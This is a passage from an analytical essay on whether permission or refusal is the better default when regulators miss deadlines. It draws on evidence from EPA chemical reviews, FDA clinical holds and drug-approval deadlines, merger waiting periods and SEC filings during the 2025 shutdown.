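Nobody seems to have compared the harm done by chemicals that entered the market under the two rules. Freedhoff suggests that the 2016 provisions might have prevented some contaminated sites, cancer clusters and lead poisoning had they always been in force. She may be right, but this is little evidence about the 90-day default, because many of the chemicals involved were in use before 1976. She notes that most of the chemicals on EPA's inventory were already on the market when the first law passed and never went through any review for new chemicals.

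Since 2016, EPA has restricted 655 (55%) of the 1,201 new chemicals in the table and barred 13 (1%) until the company supplied more information. It has banned none outright. If new chemicals before 2016 were similar, many that went on the market freely would probably have faced restrictions under the current law.

Whether those restrictions were needed is disputed. Richard Engler, a former EPA official, testified for an industry coalition in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026). He said that EPA restricts nearly every chemical unless it poses little hazard to both health and the environment, even where people are unlikely to be exposed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that the program lacked complete guidance for making consistent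 decisions, so a restriction is an uncertain sign that a chemical is dangerous.

The better default depends on how many of the chemicals would have been harmful. If only the 13 barred chemicals would have been, p is about 1%, and approval is the better default unless approving a harmful chemical does at least 91 times as much damage as blocking a good one. If every restricted chemical would have been harmful too, p is 56%, and refusal is better even when the two mistakes do equal damage.

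H is probably high, because EPA has been very slow to deal with chemicals once they are in use. In December 2016 it began studying ten of them, including asbestos, and eventually concluded that all ten presented an unreasonable risk. By early 2023 it had proposed restrictions on one and finalized none, according to GAO. A city can usually order an antenna taken down, but a chemical may already be in the water supply by the time EPA acts. This is the best reason for requiring a review before production starts.

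Delay can also reduce safety by keeping older chemicals in use. Industry representatives told the auditors that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. At a hearing in 2022, EPA's chemicals chief agreed that reviews had delayed new chemicals and that some are designed to replace riskier ones. EPA could help settle the question by reviewing, under today's standard, a random sample of the chemicals that it never formally assessed before 2016.

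### What each side wants

Chemical makers complain about both the wait and the restrictions. The American Chemistry Council's *EPA New Chemicals Program Stifling US Innovation* draws on a survey in which at least 70% of companies reported reviews lasting more than a year. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, presiding at the Senate hearing, said that Europe and Asia approve specialty chemicals for computer chips in under three months. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants an easier route for such chemicals, which its members use in small amounts and mostly in closed systems.

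Environmental health advocates told GAO that companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information at the start. They also objected to judging EPA by its speed, since the law is meant to ensure a thorough review. But Engler says missing data isn't the main reason for delay. EPA examined 94 cases in which it had to revise its engineering assessment because it received more information, and found that the repeated work could add months. It chose those cases because they had needed revision, so they don't show how common the problem is.

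Two draft bills in 2026 addressed missed deadlines. Under the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), the head of EPA would have to explain each missed deadline in writing and couldn't delegate the task. A company could suspend its review for no more than 180 days, and EPA could withhold a refund for a delay only if the company had intentionally caused the delay. The draft's section on new chemicals wouldn't let production start when the review deadline passes, but it would make restrictions harder to impose by requiring EPA, in many cases, to show that harm was more likely than not.

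The Senate draft left the length of the review periods blank. Freedhoff warned that it was unclear whether a chemical could go on the market if its period expired before EPA had finished. Allowing this would bring back the old default. Avi Kar of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, accused the Senate of creating a "glide path for increased toxic pollution", according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026). In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

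A better penalty for lateness would let production start under strict standard limits on volume, exposure and release until EPA makes its finding. New York already attaches standard terms to environmental permits that it grants by default. EPA allowed 99% of the chemicals in the table onto the market in some form, so most of these companies were waiting only to learn the terms. The 99% leaves out notices that companies withdrew, perhaps because they expected a ban, so the limits would have to be tight and the most hazardous types of chemical would have to be excluded.

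Neither draft had been formally introduced by late March, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on September 30. Without it, EPA would have nothing to refund on new notices, and section 5 would lose its only penalty for a late review. According to Aidala's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), renewing the authority was still on Congress's list for the weeks after the November elections, but larger changes to the law were unlikely. Democrats, who had objected to parts of the Senate draft, will control both chambers in the next Congress.

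## Drug trials and drug approvals at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, works under two deadlines with opposite defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, a default that chemical makers also had until 2016. But the company can't sell the finished drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. Congress tied the agency's funding to deadlines for reviewing finished drugs, and researchers have studied whether those deadlines lead to worse decisions.

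### Thirty days to stop a trial

Before a first human trial, the sponsor (the company or university responsible for the trial) sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency tells the sponsor the trial is on clinical hold. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

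A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can hold an early trial if it would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. It can hold a later trial for the same reasons, or if the design is clearly too weak to meet the trial's aims. Doubt about whether the drug works isn't among the listed grounds for holding an early trial, which keeps the review narrow enough to finish in a month.

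Suppose the FDA receives an IND on June 1, 2027. If the agency doesn't respond, the sponsor can give the first dose on July 1. But on June 28 a reviewer decides that the animal studies don't support the proposed dose. The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor first. If that fails, it can impose a clinical hold by telephone that day and has until July 28 to explain it in writing. The sponsor sends a complete response on August 16, which gives the FDA until September 15 to review it. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still can't begin, because a held trial needs the agency's explicit notice to proceed.

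If the FDA doesn't respond, a trial can therefore go ahead unless it is already on hold, in which case it stays blocked. This makes sense, because a reviewer who has imposed a hold has found a specific fault, and the chance of harm is higher. But the FDA faces no penalty for a slow second review, and the sponsor can seek reconsideration only through the agency's own ombudsman and dispute process. By contrast, a developer in New South Wales can take a council to court when its decision is late.

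The rule has an exception for research on patients who can't give informed consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. The FDA must answer these applications in writing within 30 days, but the trial can't start without written authorization, according to CustomsMobile's *Title 21*, a copy of the regulations. These patients can't read the consent form and decline, which would otherwise provide a second check against a dangerous trial.

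When the FDA wrote its hold procedures, some commenters wanted sponsors to have the right to speak to the reviewer before a hold took effect. Another commenter wanted holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that the procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time. If an appeal suspended the hold, a sponsor could appeal on day 29 and start dosing on day 30.

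The FDA can still step in after day 30. A hold on a trial already under way bars new participants, and those already enrolled are expected to stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Permission by silence is therefore much less risky for a drug trial than for an antenna, where the city has to sue to stop a company that has a deemed approval. The FDA's power to impose a hold also lowers H, the loss from letting a harmful application through, though a hold can't undo an injury from the first dose.

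### How often the FDA objects

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial investigational new drug applications (INDs) and put 125, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Reviewers most often cited problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacture, followed by trial design and then animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, so sponsors could fix many of the faults. A large minority of sponsors waited longer or gave up.

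The hold rate for cancer drugs was similar. *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024) describes an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products whose sponsors filed between 2014 and 2017. The agency put 75 of them (7.8%) on hold, two thirds before the first human trial began. The usual reasons were concerns about safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, or who could take part.

Drugs made from plants, which can be hard to characterize chemically, have more trouble getting through the first 30 days of review. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 botanical INDs that the FDA received through 2020. About a quarter were on hold or withdrawn at the end of the first 30 days. It makes sense to count withdrawals because a sponsor that expects a hold can withdraw its application first, and the FDA's objection then doesn't appear in ordinary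 hold statistics.

The FDA put trials on hold an average of 664 times a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 a year in the previous five years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* review summarized in the Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%, so holds per application rose by only about 16%.

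The trend also differs by type of product. Holds at the drug center rose from 198 in 2012 to 380 in fiscal 2022, while holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. About a third of the drug center's 380 holds were partial, meaning they stopped only some of the work under an IND. All these totals include holds on trials that had already started, so they don't show what share of new applications the FDA stops.

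A reviewer who hasn't finished by day 29 could impose a hold for lack of information, which would be the equivalent of a defensive denial under this clock. The published figures don't include the day the FDA imposed each hold, so they can't show how often this happens. But even if all 125 holds in 2013 had been defensive, more than nine in ten sponsors would have avoided one.

A low hold rate could also mean that nobody read the applications, as may have happened with some new chemicals before 2016. But in the botanical study, the FDA explicitly designated 69% of the cancer applications and 58% of the others "safe to proceed" within the first 30 days. Most of those trials could therefore begin because a reviewer had cleared them, rather than because the 30 days had passed without a response.

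### China copies the rule

China required explicit approval for each drug trial until July 2018, when its drug regulator adopted implied permission. A sponsor could begin a trial if it heard no objection within 60 working days after the regulator accepted the application. That is about 12 weeks, nearly three times the American limit. The legislature wrote the rule into the Drug Administration Law in 2019. In September 2025, the regulator introduced a 30-working-day review for certain innovative drugs, cutting their wait to about six weeks.

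The change should have shortened waits, but a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect of the new default because China was also hiring many more reviewers and clearing a large backlog in those years. A fairer test would compare objection rates as well as decision times before and after July 2018. A sharp rise in objections in the last few days of the 60-day window would suggest defensive denials.

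Evidence on what happens after trials start is limited. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found that 298 of 9,542 registered drug trials, or 3.1%, were suspended, all by their sponsors. The FDA, by contrast, imposes hundreds of holds a year. The Chinese regulator may have raised its concerns privately or before the trials began, and the registry would still attribute a suspension made under pressure to the sponsor. But permission by silence is safer when the reviewer visibly uses its power to stop trials later, and the registry contains no sign that the Chinese regulator does.

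### Deadlines backed by the agency's budget

A company with a finished drug files a new drug application, which can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA first spends up to 60 days checking whether it can review the application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that the agency turned away 73 of 1,180 new drug applications, or 6.2%, at this stage.

The deadlines for the main review come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and the agency accepted targets for speed. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six months. Priority applications are for drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatments. When Congress renewed the program in 1997, the target for standard drugs began moving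 to ten months. The targets are still ten and six months, though for drugs with a new active ingredient the count now starts after the 60-day check.

Congress has to renew the program every five years. According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), the FDA would lose the program if it missed its targets. That put tens of millions of dollars in salaries at risk. EPA's chemicals office faces a far weaker penalty, because it loses only one company's fee when a review is late.

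The fees also paid for reviewers to meet the deadlines. Staff at the FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though the fees did not fund all of that growth.

The targets apply to a share of all applications, so once a standard drug passes its limit, approving it the next week does no more for the FDA's record than approving it six months later. A reviewer with one late file and one nearly due therefore has good reason to work on the one nearly due.

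Deemed approval would be a poor default for finished drugs. The FDA approves around 60% of new drug applications, so if the other 40% were all harmful, p would be 0.4. By the test of defaults, deemed approval would then be better only if approving a bad drug did less than 1.5 times as much damage as blocking a good one. For new trials, p is 0.089, which raises the limit to about ten times. A first trial also exposes far fewer people than a drug on the market. Both values of p count every application the FDA stopped as harmful, although many had gaps the company could fix.

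### Approvals bunch before the deadline

The user-fee deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance of approval among drugs still waiting, relative to a baseline. They adjusted for the year of submission, the 50 largest drug companies and the size of the FDA's staff.

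For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, approval was unusually unlikely in the sixth month.

The best evidence comes from standard drugs, because their deadline moved. The table gives the relative chance of approval in each month.

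| Month of review | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it. A habit of finishing reviews after about a year couldn't explain that shift. However, many of the monthly figures are imprecise, and under the ten-month deadline the difference between month 10 and the two months after it could be chance.

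The smaller rise in approvals in months 15 and 16 under the 12-month deadline matches Carpenter and Grimmer's model, in which approvals cluster again well after the deadline. Some of those later approvals may also be of drugs that the FDA refused once and then reviewed again with more data.

### Are the last-minute approvals less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the best-known estimates in 2008, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. Once on sale, the drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and 3.3 times the odds of the maker discontinuing a dosage form. All three estimates had wide margins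 of error.

FDA economists challenged these results in the same journal that year, and a dispute over their robustness followed. The 2012 article by Carpenter and colleagues used a longer sample, covering 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006, so its estimates are the better ones to quote. The model accounted for the disease each drug treated, the number of existing drugs for that disease, the drug's priority review status, the company's experience and the year. The last column below gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the published standard errors.

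| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, 2008 | Odds ratio, 2012 | Range for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The estimate for discontinued dosage forms fell by more than half and could now be due to chance. The other two remained statistically significant, but their ranges are very wide because so few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. If the FDA eventually withdraws 3% of the drugs it approves at other times, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that it withdraws about 18% of those it approves just before a deadline. At the ends of the range, the figure would be about 4% or 50%. The study is decent evidence that last-minute approvals had more problems, but its estimates of how many more are very imprecise.

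Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end. The researchers checked which drugs approved between 1986 and 2006 had gone before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses a drug's risks in public. Drugs under the deadlines were significantly less likely to have had a committee review than drugs from before 1992.

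This is only suggestive, because much else about drug review changed after 1992. Among drugs under the deadlines, those approved in the last two months were also less likely to have had a committee review, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. If the explanation is right, many of these drugs would still have been approved after a longer review, but with better warnings or doses.

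### Other studies of the same deadlines

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found no such pattern in the FDA's own database. Two of the five researchers were among the FDA economists who had challenged the 2008 study. The paper covered 219 new drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 on and launched before the end of 2009. Thirty of them later received black-box warnings, and 11 left the market for safety reasons. Neither outcome was associated with when in the review period the FDA approved the drug.

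With only 11 withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also left out drugs submitted in the first years of the program, when the 12-month deadline produced the sharpest peak. Still, the study weakens the earlier finding, especially for the ten-month deadline that applies today.

A third study, in *JAMA*, covered every new drug and biological product that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them until February 2017. It counted the FDA's public safety warnings as well as withdrawals and new black-box warnings, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Safety problems were nearly twice as frequent among products approved close to the deadline. Counting more kinds of problems gave this study more events, which may be why it found a difference and the FDA's researchers didn't.

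In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues examined whether new drugs became less safe overall after the 1992 user-fee law. They found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law.

That result doesn't contradict the others. Suppose 5% of new drugs received a black-box warning before the deadlines were introduced. Afterwards, the FDA approves half of its drugs in the last two months before their deadlines, and 8% of those receive a warning, compared with 2% of the rest. Last-minute approvals look four times as risky, but the overall rate is still 5%. This could happen if the extra reviewers improved some reviews while the deadlines made others worse. It could also happen if the deadlines affected only the timing of each approval.

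### Rushing or selection

No one assigned drugs to approval dates at random, so the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve a drug with excellent results early, while one with troubling side effects takes until the deadline even if nobody rushes. Drugs approved after the deadline have often been refused once and resubmitted with more evidence. If this explanation is right, the drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline are the ones that were just good enough to pass the first time.

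Carpenter and colleagues tried in two ways to rule out the explanation that last-minute drugs had more problems because difficult drugs take longer to review. They matched each last-minute drug with similar drugs approved at other times, which helps only if the important differences appear in the data, and a reviewer's private unease about a liver test doesn't appear there. They also compared last-minute drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same point in the review before the deadlines existed. The results again pointed to more problems among the last-minute drugs. Difficult drugs took longer before 1992 too, so their longer reviews are harder to use as an explanation for this result. But the deadlines may have led the FDA to approve difficult drugs in those months that it would otherwise have approved later, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of a rushed review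 from that of a different mix of drugs.

A drug's popularity could also explain part of the difference. Begosh and colleagues found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a black-box warning, probably because wider use reveals rare side effects. If the FDA worked hardest to meet its deadlines for drugs that many patients were waiting for, those drugs would receive more warnings even if their reviews were equally careful. The 2012 study's list of controls doesn't include the number of prescriptions.

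All these studies leave out the drugs that the FDA refused. A refusal also meets the deadline, returns the work to the company, and risks the agency's reputation much less than approving a dangerous drug does. Refusals may therefore cluster before the deadline, as approvals do. Carpenter and colleagues excluded unapproved drugs partly because the FDA doesn't consistently release data on them. After years of research, we still don't know how many defensive denials the deadline causes. The FDA could answer the question by publishing the date of every refusal and what became of the drug.

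### December approvals

Some of the rush is unrelated to legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected approval dates from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, whose regulators have different time limits. They found that 18.64% of approvals came in December, when an even spread would put 8.3% in each month. December's share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. American approvals were also 45.5% more common in the last third of a month than in the other two.

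Approvals surged before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. The FDA's yearly count of its output ends in September, so an official quota would produce a surge at that point rather than in December. The researchers concluded that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The American estimate is the less certain of the two, and on its own it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Side-effect reports are also a rough measure, since they rise with the number of patients and don't prove that the drug caused the harm. But the American pattern persisted when the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used. There were also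 more reports after especially crowded Decembers.

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs that drugs approved in December already differed from others before review. The December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. Companies might also have timed weak applications to fall due in December, hoping for a lax review, so the researchers used submission dates to work out when each American drug was due for a decision. Drugs approved in December had more reported side effects than others, but drugs due in December did not. Companies are therefore unlikely to have caused the pattern, though reviewers may still have left the most doubtful applications until the end of the year.

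The paper also estimates the harm. American and European regulators approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug from another month drew about 1,200 reports of side effects. An extra 20% across those 77 drugs comes to about 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involved a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. These estimates assume that rushed reviews caused every extra reported death, so they suggest the problem could be large but are less reliable as a count of deaths. They also leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

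The December study suggests that removing a deadline wouldn't remove the rush, because reviewers would still have year-ends and holidays. It also suggests a remedy that leaves the deadlines in place. Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators hold drugs approved at the end of the year and look at them again in early January before letting them onto the market. A similar second look at drugs approved in the last two months before a user-fee deadline would make patients wait a few weeks longer. It would work best if a different reviewer did it and the FDA's speed statistics counted the first decision, so that the second reviewer had no deadline to meet.

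### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, such as treatments for a public health crisis. A company with a voucher can expect a decision within one to two months of submitting its final application, instead of ten or more. To decide that quickly, the agency planned to review much of the material in advance and then bring specialists from different offices together to make the decision.

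The evidence so far is mixed on whether this is safe. In the *JAMA* study, products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety problems than the rest. But those were probably the drugs with the clearest evidence, and the vouchers go to drugs officials consider important, whose evidence may be much less clear. Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs had about 3.5 times the odds of a later black-box warning, though that may reflect how new the drugs were rather than how quickly the FDA reviewed them.

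Black-box warnings and safety withdrawals usually come years after approval, so it is too early to judge from the first voucher drugs whether the reviews were good enough. In the meantime, the FDA could have a second team recheck each voucher drug's label within a few months of approval, because the label is what a two-month review is most likely to rush. If those teams keep adding warnings that the original application already supported, the clock is too short.

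## Mergers and share offerings that proceed after a waiting period

To complete most large mergers, American companies notify the government, wait, and go ahead unless officials step in, much as a sponsor does to start a drug trial. Share offerings have had a similar rule since 1933, but companies nearly always give up the right to use it so that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can read their filings first. When a government shutdown sent most of those staff home in October 2025, some companies relied on the waiting period instead.

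Both rules set a waiting period, and no one has to approve anything at the end of it.

### Thirty days for a merger

Until 1976, companies could merge before antitrust officials had properly examined the deal. Even if officials later proved the merger was illegal, judges often wouldn't break up the combined company, according to the Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires the parties to most large deals to notify both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. The penalty for closing early is up to $53,088 a day.

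An agency that wants to stop a deal has to sue. In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve for $945 million, a deal that would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A judge blocked the deal. In another case it filed that year, over coatings for medical devices, the FTC lost, but the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of one business.

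The agency can make the wait much longer by issuing a second request, a demand for more documents and data. The parties then can't close until 30 days after both have substantially complied. The buyer can also withdraw its notification and refile within two business days, which starts another 30 days without another fee. Buyers do this to avoid a second request, much as dam owners refile to avoid a refusal, but the merger rules allow only one free refiling. Companies that get a second request often sign a timing agreement, promising not to close for some weeks after the law would let them.

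Suppose two companies file on March 1, 2027. The waiting period would end on March 31, but the buyer withdraws its filing that day and refiles on April 2. The new period would end on a Sunday, so it runs to Monday, May 3, when the agency issues a second request. The companies finish complying on November 1. They could normally close after December 1, but they have agreed to wait 60 days instead of 30, so they can't close until after December 31, ten months after they first filed.

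The companies could have refused to sign the agreement. The agency would then have had to decide by December 1 whether to sue, and an agency short of time might sue just to avoid losing its chance. Such a suit would resemble a defensive denial, though it would burden the agency, which would have to defend its case in court. Reviews after a second request have been getting shorter in 2026, according to the law firm Akin (2026).

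### How many deals the agencies stop to examine

The annual report gives these figures by fiscal year, which ends in September. The agencies can end the waiting period early if the parties ask ("early termination").

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early termination requested | Early termination granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 1,133 | 861 |
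| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 911 | 265 |

In 2025 the agencies opened initial investigations into only 9.7% of eligible deals. They took action against 16 reported deals, less than 1% of the total. If those were the only harmful ones, letting deals proceed when the agencies don't respond is a better default than blocking them, unless allowing a harmful merger does more than about 120 times as much damage as blocking a good one. The share of harmful deals could be higher, because this count leaves out any that the agencies missed.

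When the agencies grant early termination of the waiting period, companies know that an official has looked at the deal and has no objection. From 2022 to 2024 the agencies granted it in 8 of 2,983 cases, so nearly every harmless deal waited the full period. A company that heard nothing for 30 days also couldn't tell whether anyone had reviewed its filing.

In February 2025, the agencies introduced a longer form to make the first 30 days more useful. It required companies to give more information about themselves and their markets. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the FTC appealed.

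### The letters of 2021

The number of reported deals more than doubled in fiscal 2021. That August the FTC announced that it had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it couldn't fully investigate in time. In them, the FTC warned that its investigation remained open, that it might later find the deal unlawful, and that companies that completed their deals did so "at their own risk". CFO Dive reported that Holly Vedova, who ran the agency's competition bureau, blamed a "tidal wave" of filings.

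The letters didn't change the law. The Act already covers an agency's failure to act, as Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* points out. The parties can close once the waiting period ends, but they can still be sued later. A letter also wouldn't usually have let a nervous buyer withdraw, because few merger contracts make closing depend on the absence of a pending investigation, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021). Many companies that received a letter were therefore probably bound to close anyway.

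If the agencies had issued second requests at the 2020 rate shown in the table, they would have issued about 196 over the next two years. They issued 113, so they may have let through about 83 deals that they would have examined with full staffing. This would matter less if the additional deals had been small, but the share worth at least $1 billion rose in both years. The additional deals may still have raised fewer competition problems for some other reason, so 83 is only a rough estimate.

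More time doesn't always lead to a decision either. A statement on the FTC's website about the letters describes a deal whose parties voluntarily extended the timing several times. The agency still ordered no divestiture, although every commissioner had reason to believe the deal was illegal.

### Twenty days for a share offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, which describes its business, finances and risks. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect 20 days after filing. In practice, companies include a sentence on the cover that postpones the effective date until the SEC acts, called a delaying amendment. Staff then send comments, the company revises the document, and the SEC declares it effective (Ervine, 2025, *Corp Fin’s Updated Shutdown Guidance*). If a company leaves the sentence out, staff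 normally call and have the company add it.

Companies accept this partly because the SEC can issue a stop order, which bars further use of the registration statement. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, also want the review. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* (2025) reported one securities lawyer's view that companies and underwriters find it hard to be comfortable with a document while the SEC's comments are unresolved.

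### What happened in the shutdown

On September 30, 2025, with funding about to lapse, the SEC announced that after 5:30 p.m. its staff couldn't act on requests to make registration statements effective (*Announcement Regarding Pending Registration Statements and Offering Statements*, 2025). The shutdown began just after midnight, and fewer than 400 of the SEC's more than 4,200 employees stayed at work, according to Fox Business' *'Make IPOs great again'*.

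The electronic filing system stayed open under an existing contract, and the days of the shutdown still counted toward deadlines. Staff guidance that evening reminded companies that they could remove the delaying amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown on the SEC* (2025). A company that deleted that sentence also had to add another stating that the document would take effect under section 8(a).

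Price was the obstacle, because a company going public normally advertises a range and sets the final price just before trading, but the guidance required a fixed price in the filing, 20 days ahead. MapLight Therapeutics, a biotech company, accepted this requirement on October 6 and offered 14.75 million shares at $17. Three days later, the SEC's staff said they wouldn't object if companies left the final price out. MapLight's filing took effect on October 26, and it was apparently the first operating company to go public this way during a shutdown, according to *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (Ervine, 2025).

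Larger companies followed, including Navan, which makes travel software and raised about $923 million at the end of October, according to Skift's *Navan’s Share Price Fell 20% on Its First Day of Trading*. Funds that hold the smaller cryptocurrencies Solana, Litecoin and HBAR also began trading that week, and InvestmentNews' *IPO, crypto ETF approvals go through SEC triage as shutdown drags on* (2025) reported that fund issuers had used the 20-day rule. The head of one fund company said his Solana fund would have launched regardless of the shutdown. Other companies preferred to wait. According to Semafor's *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public*, Unilever postponed the spinoff of its ice cream business, and the chipmaker Cerebras withdrew its offering.

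The best count comes from Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), in *Taking the Plunge*. Between October 1 and November 6 they found 132 filings that chose automatic effectiveness:

| Purpose of the filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Letting existing investors resell shares | 51 |
| Ordinary initial public offering | 30 |
| Offering by a shell company formed to buy a private business | 20 |
| Further share sale by a public company | 10 |
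| Direct listing | 2 |
| Other | 19 |

Most companies that filed in those weeks kept the delaying amendment. The 132 filings that used the route include some that had not taken effect when the count ended. Only 23 filings used it in the 2018–19 shutdown, and Wang and colleagues know of none that took effect. The greater length of the later shutdown and the relief on pricing probably both contributed to the increase.

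### After the staff came back

The shutdown ended on November 12 after 43 days, and staff returned the next day. Companies had filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown. Earlier guidance had warned that staff might ask companies to restore the delaying amendment, but the SEC now said companies didn't need to, according to Morrison (2025), in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*. A company that had started its 20-day period could let it finish even though the reviewers were back at work.

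*Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee 2026) reports that everyone else's new filings waited about 70 days for a first round of comments when the SEC reopened, and about 30 days by March 2026. Staff shortened the wait partly by pausing their regular reviews of companies that were already public, the kind of side effect that Gersen and O'Connell had warned of.

Navan's shares fell 20% on their first day of trading. In December the company announced that its sales and marketing spending had risen 39% in a quarter and that its finance chief was leaving. Investors have since sued, alleging that the registration statement was misleading. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Glancy Prongay, the shares had traded as low as $9.20 by the time the suit began, compared with an offer price of $25.

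This is weak evidence that the missing review mattered. Investors also sue over offerings that the SEC has fully reviewed, and SEC chair Paul Atkins said the companies using the route were in the final phase of staff comments. A better test would compare later corrections and lawsuits for all 132 filings with those for similar filings that the SEC reviewed.

### When nobody is watching

Treating silence as permission makes sense if silence usually means that a reviewer looked and found nothing wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 filings contain a serious misstatement, and a reviewer catches 18 of them when she is at work. Of the 982 filings that get through, two are bad, or about 0.2%. If she is away, all 1,000 get through and 2% are bad. By the test of defaults, permission by silence is better than refusal by silence only if a bad filing does less than 490 times as much damage as blocking a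 good one when she is at work, or less than 49 times as much when she is away.

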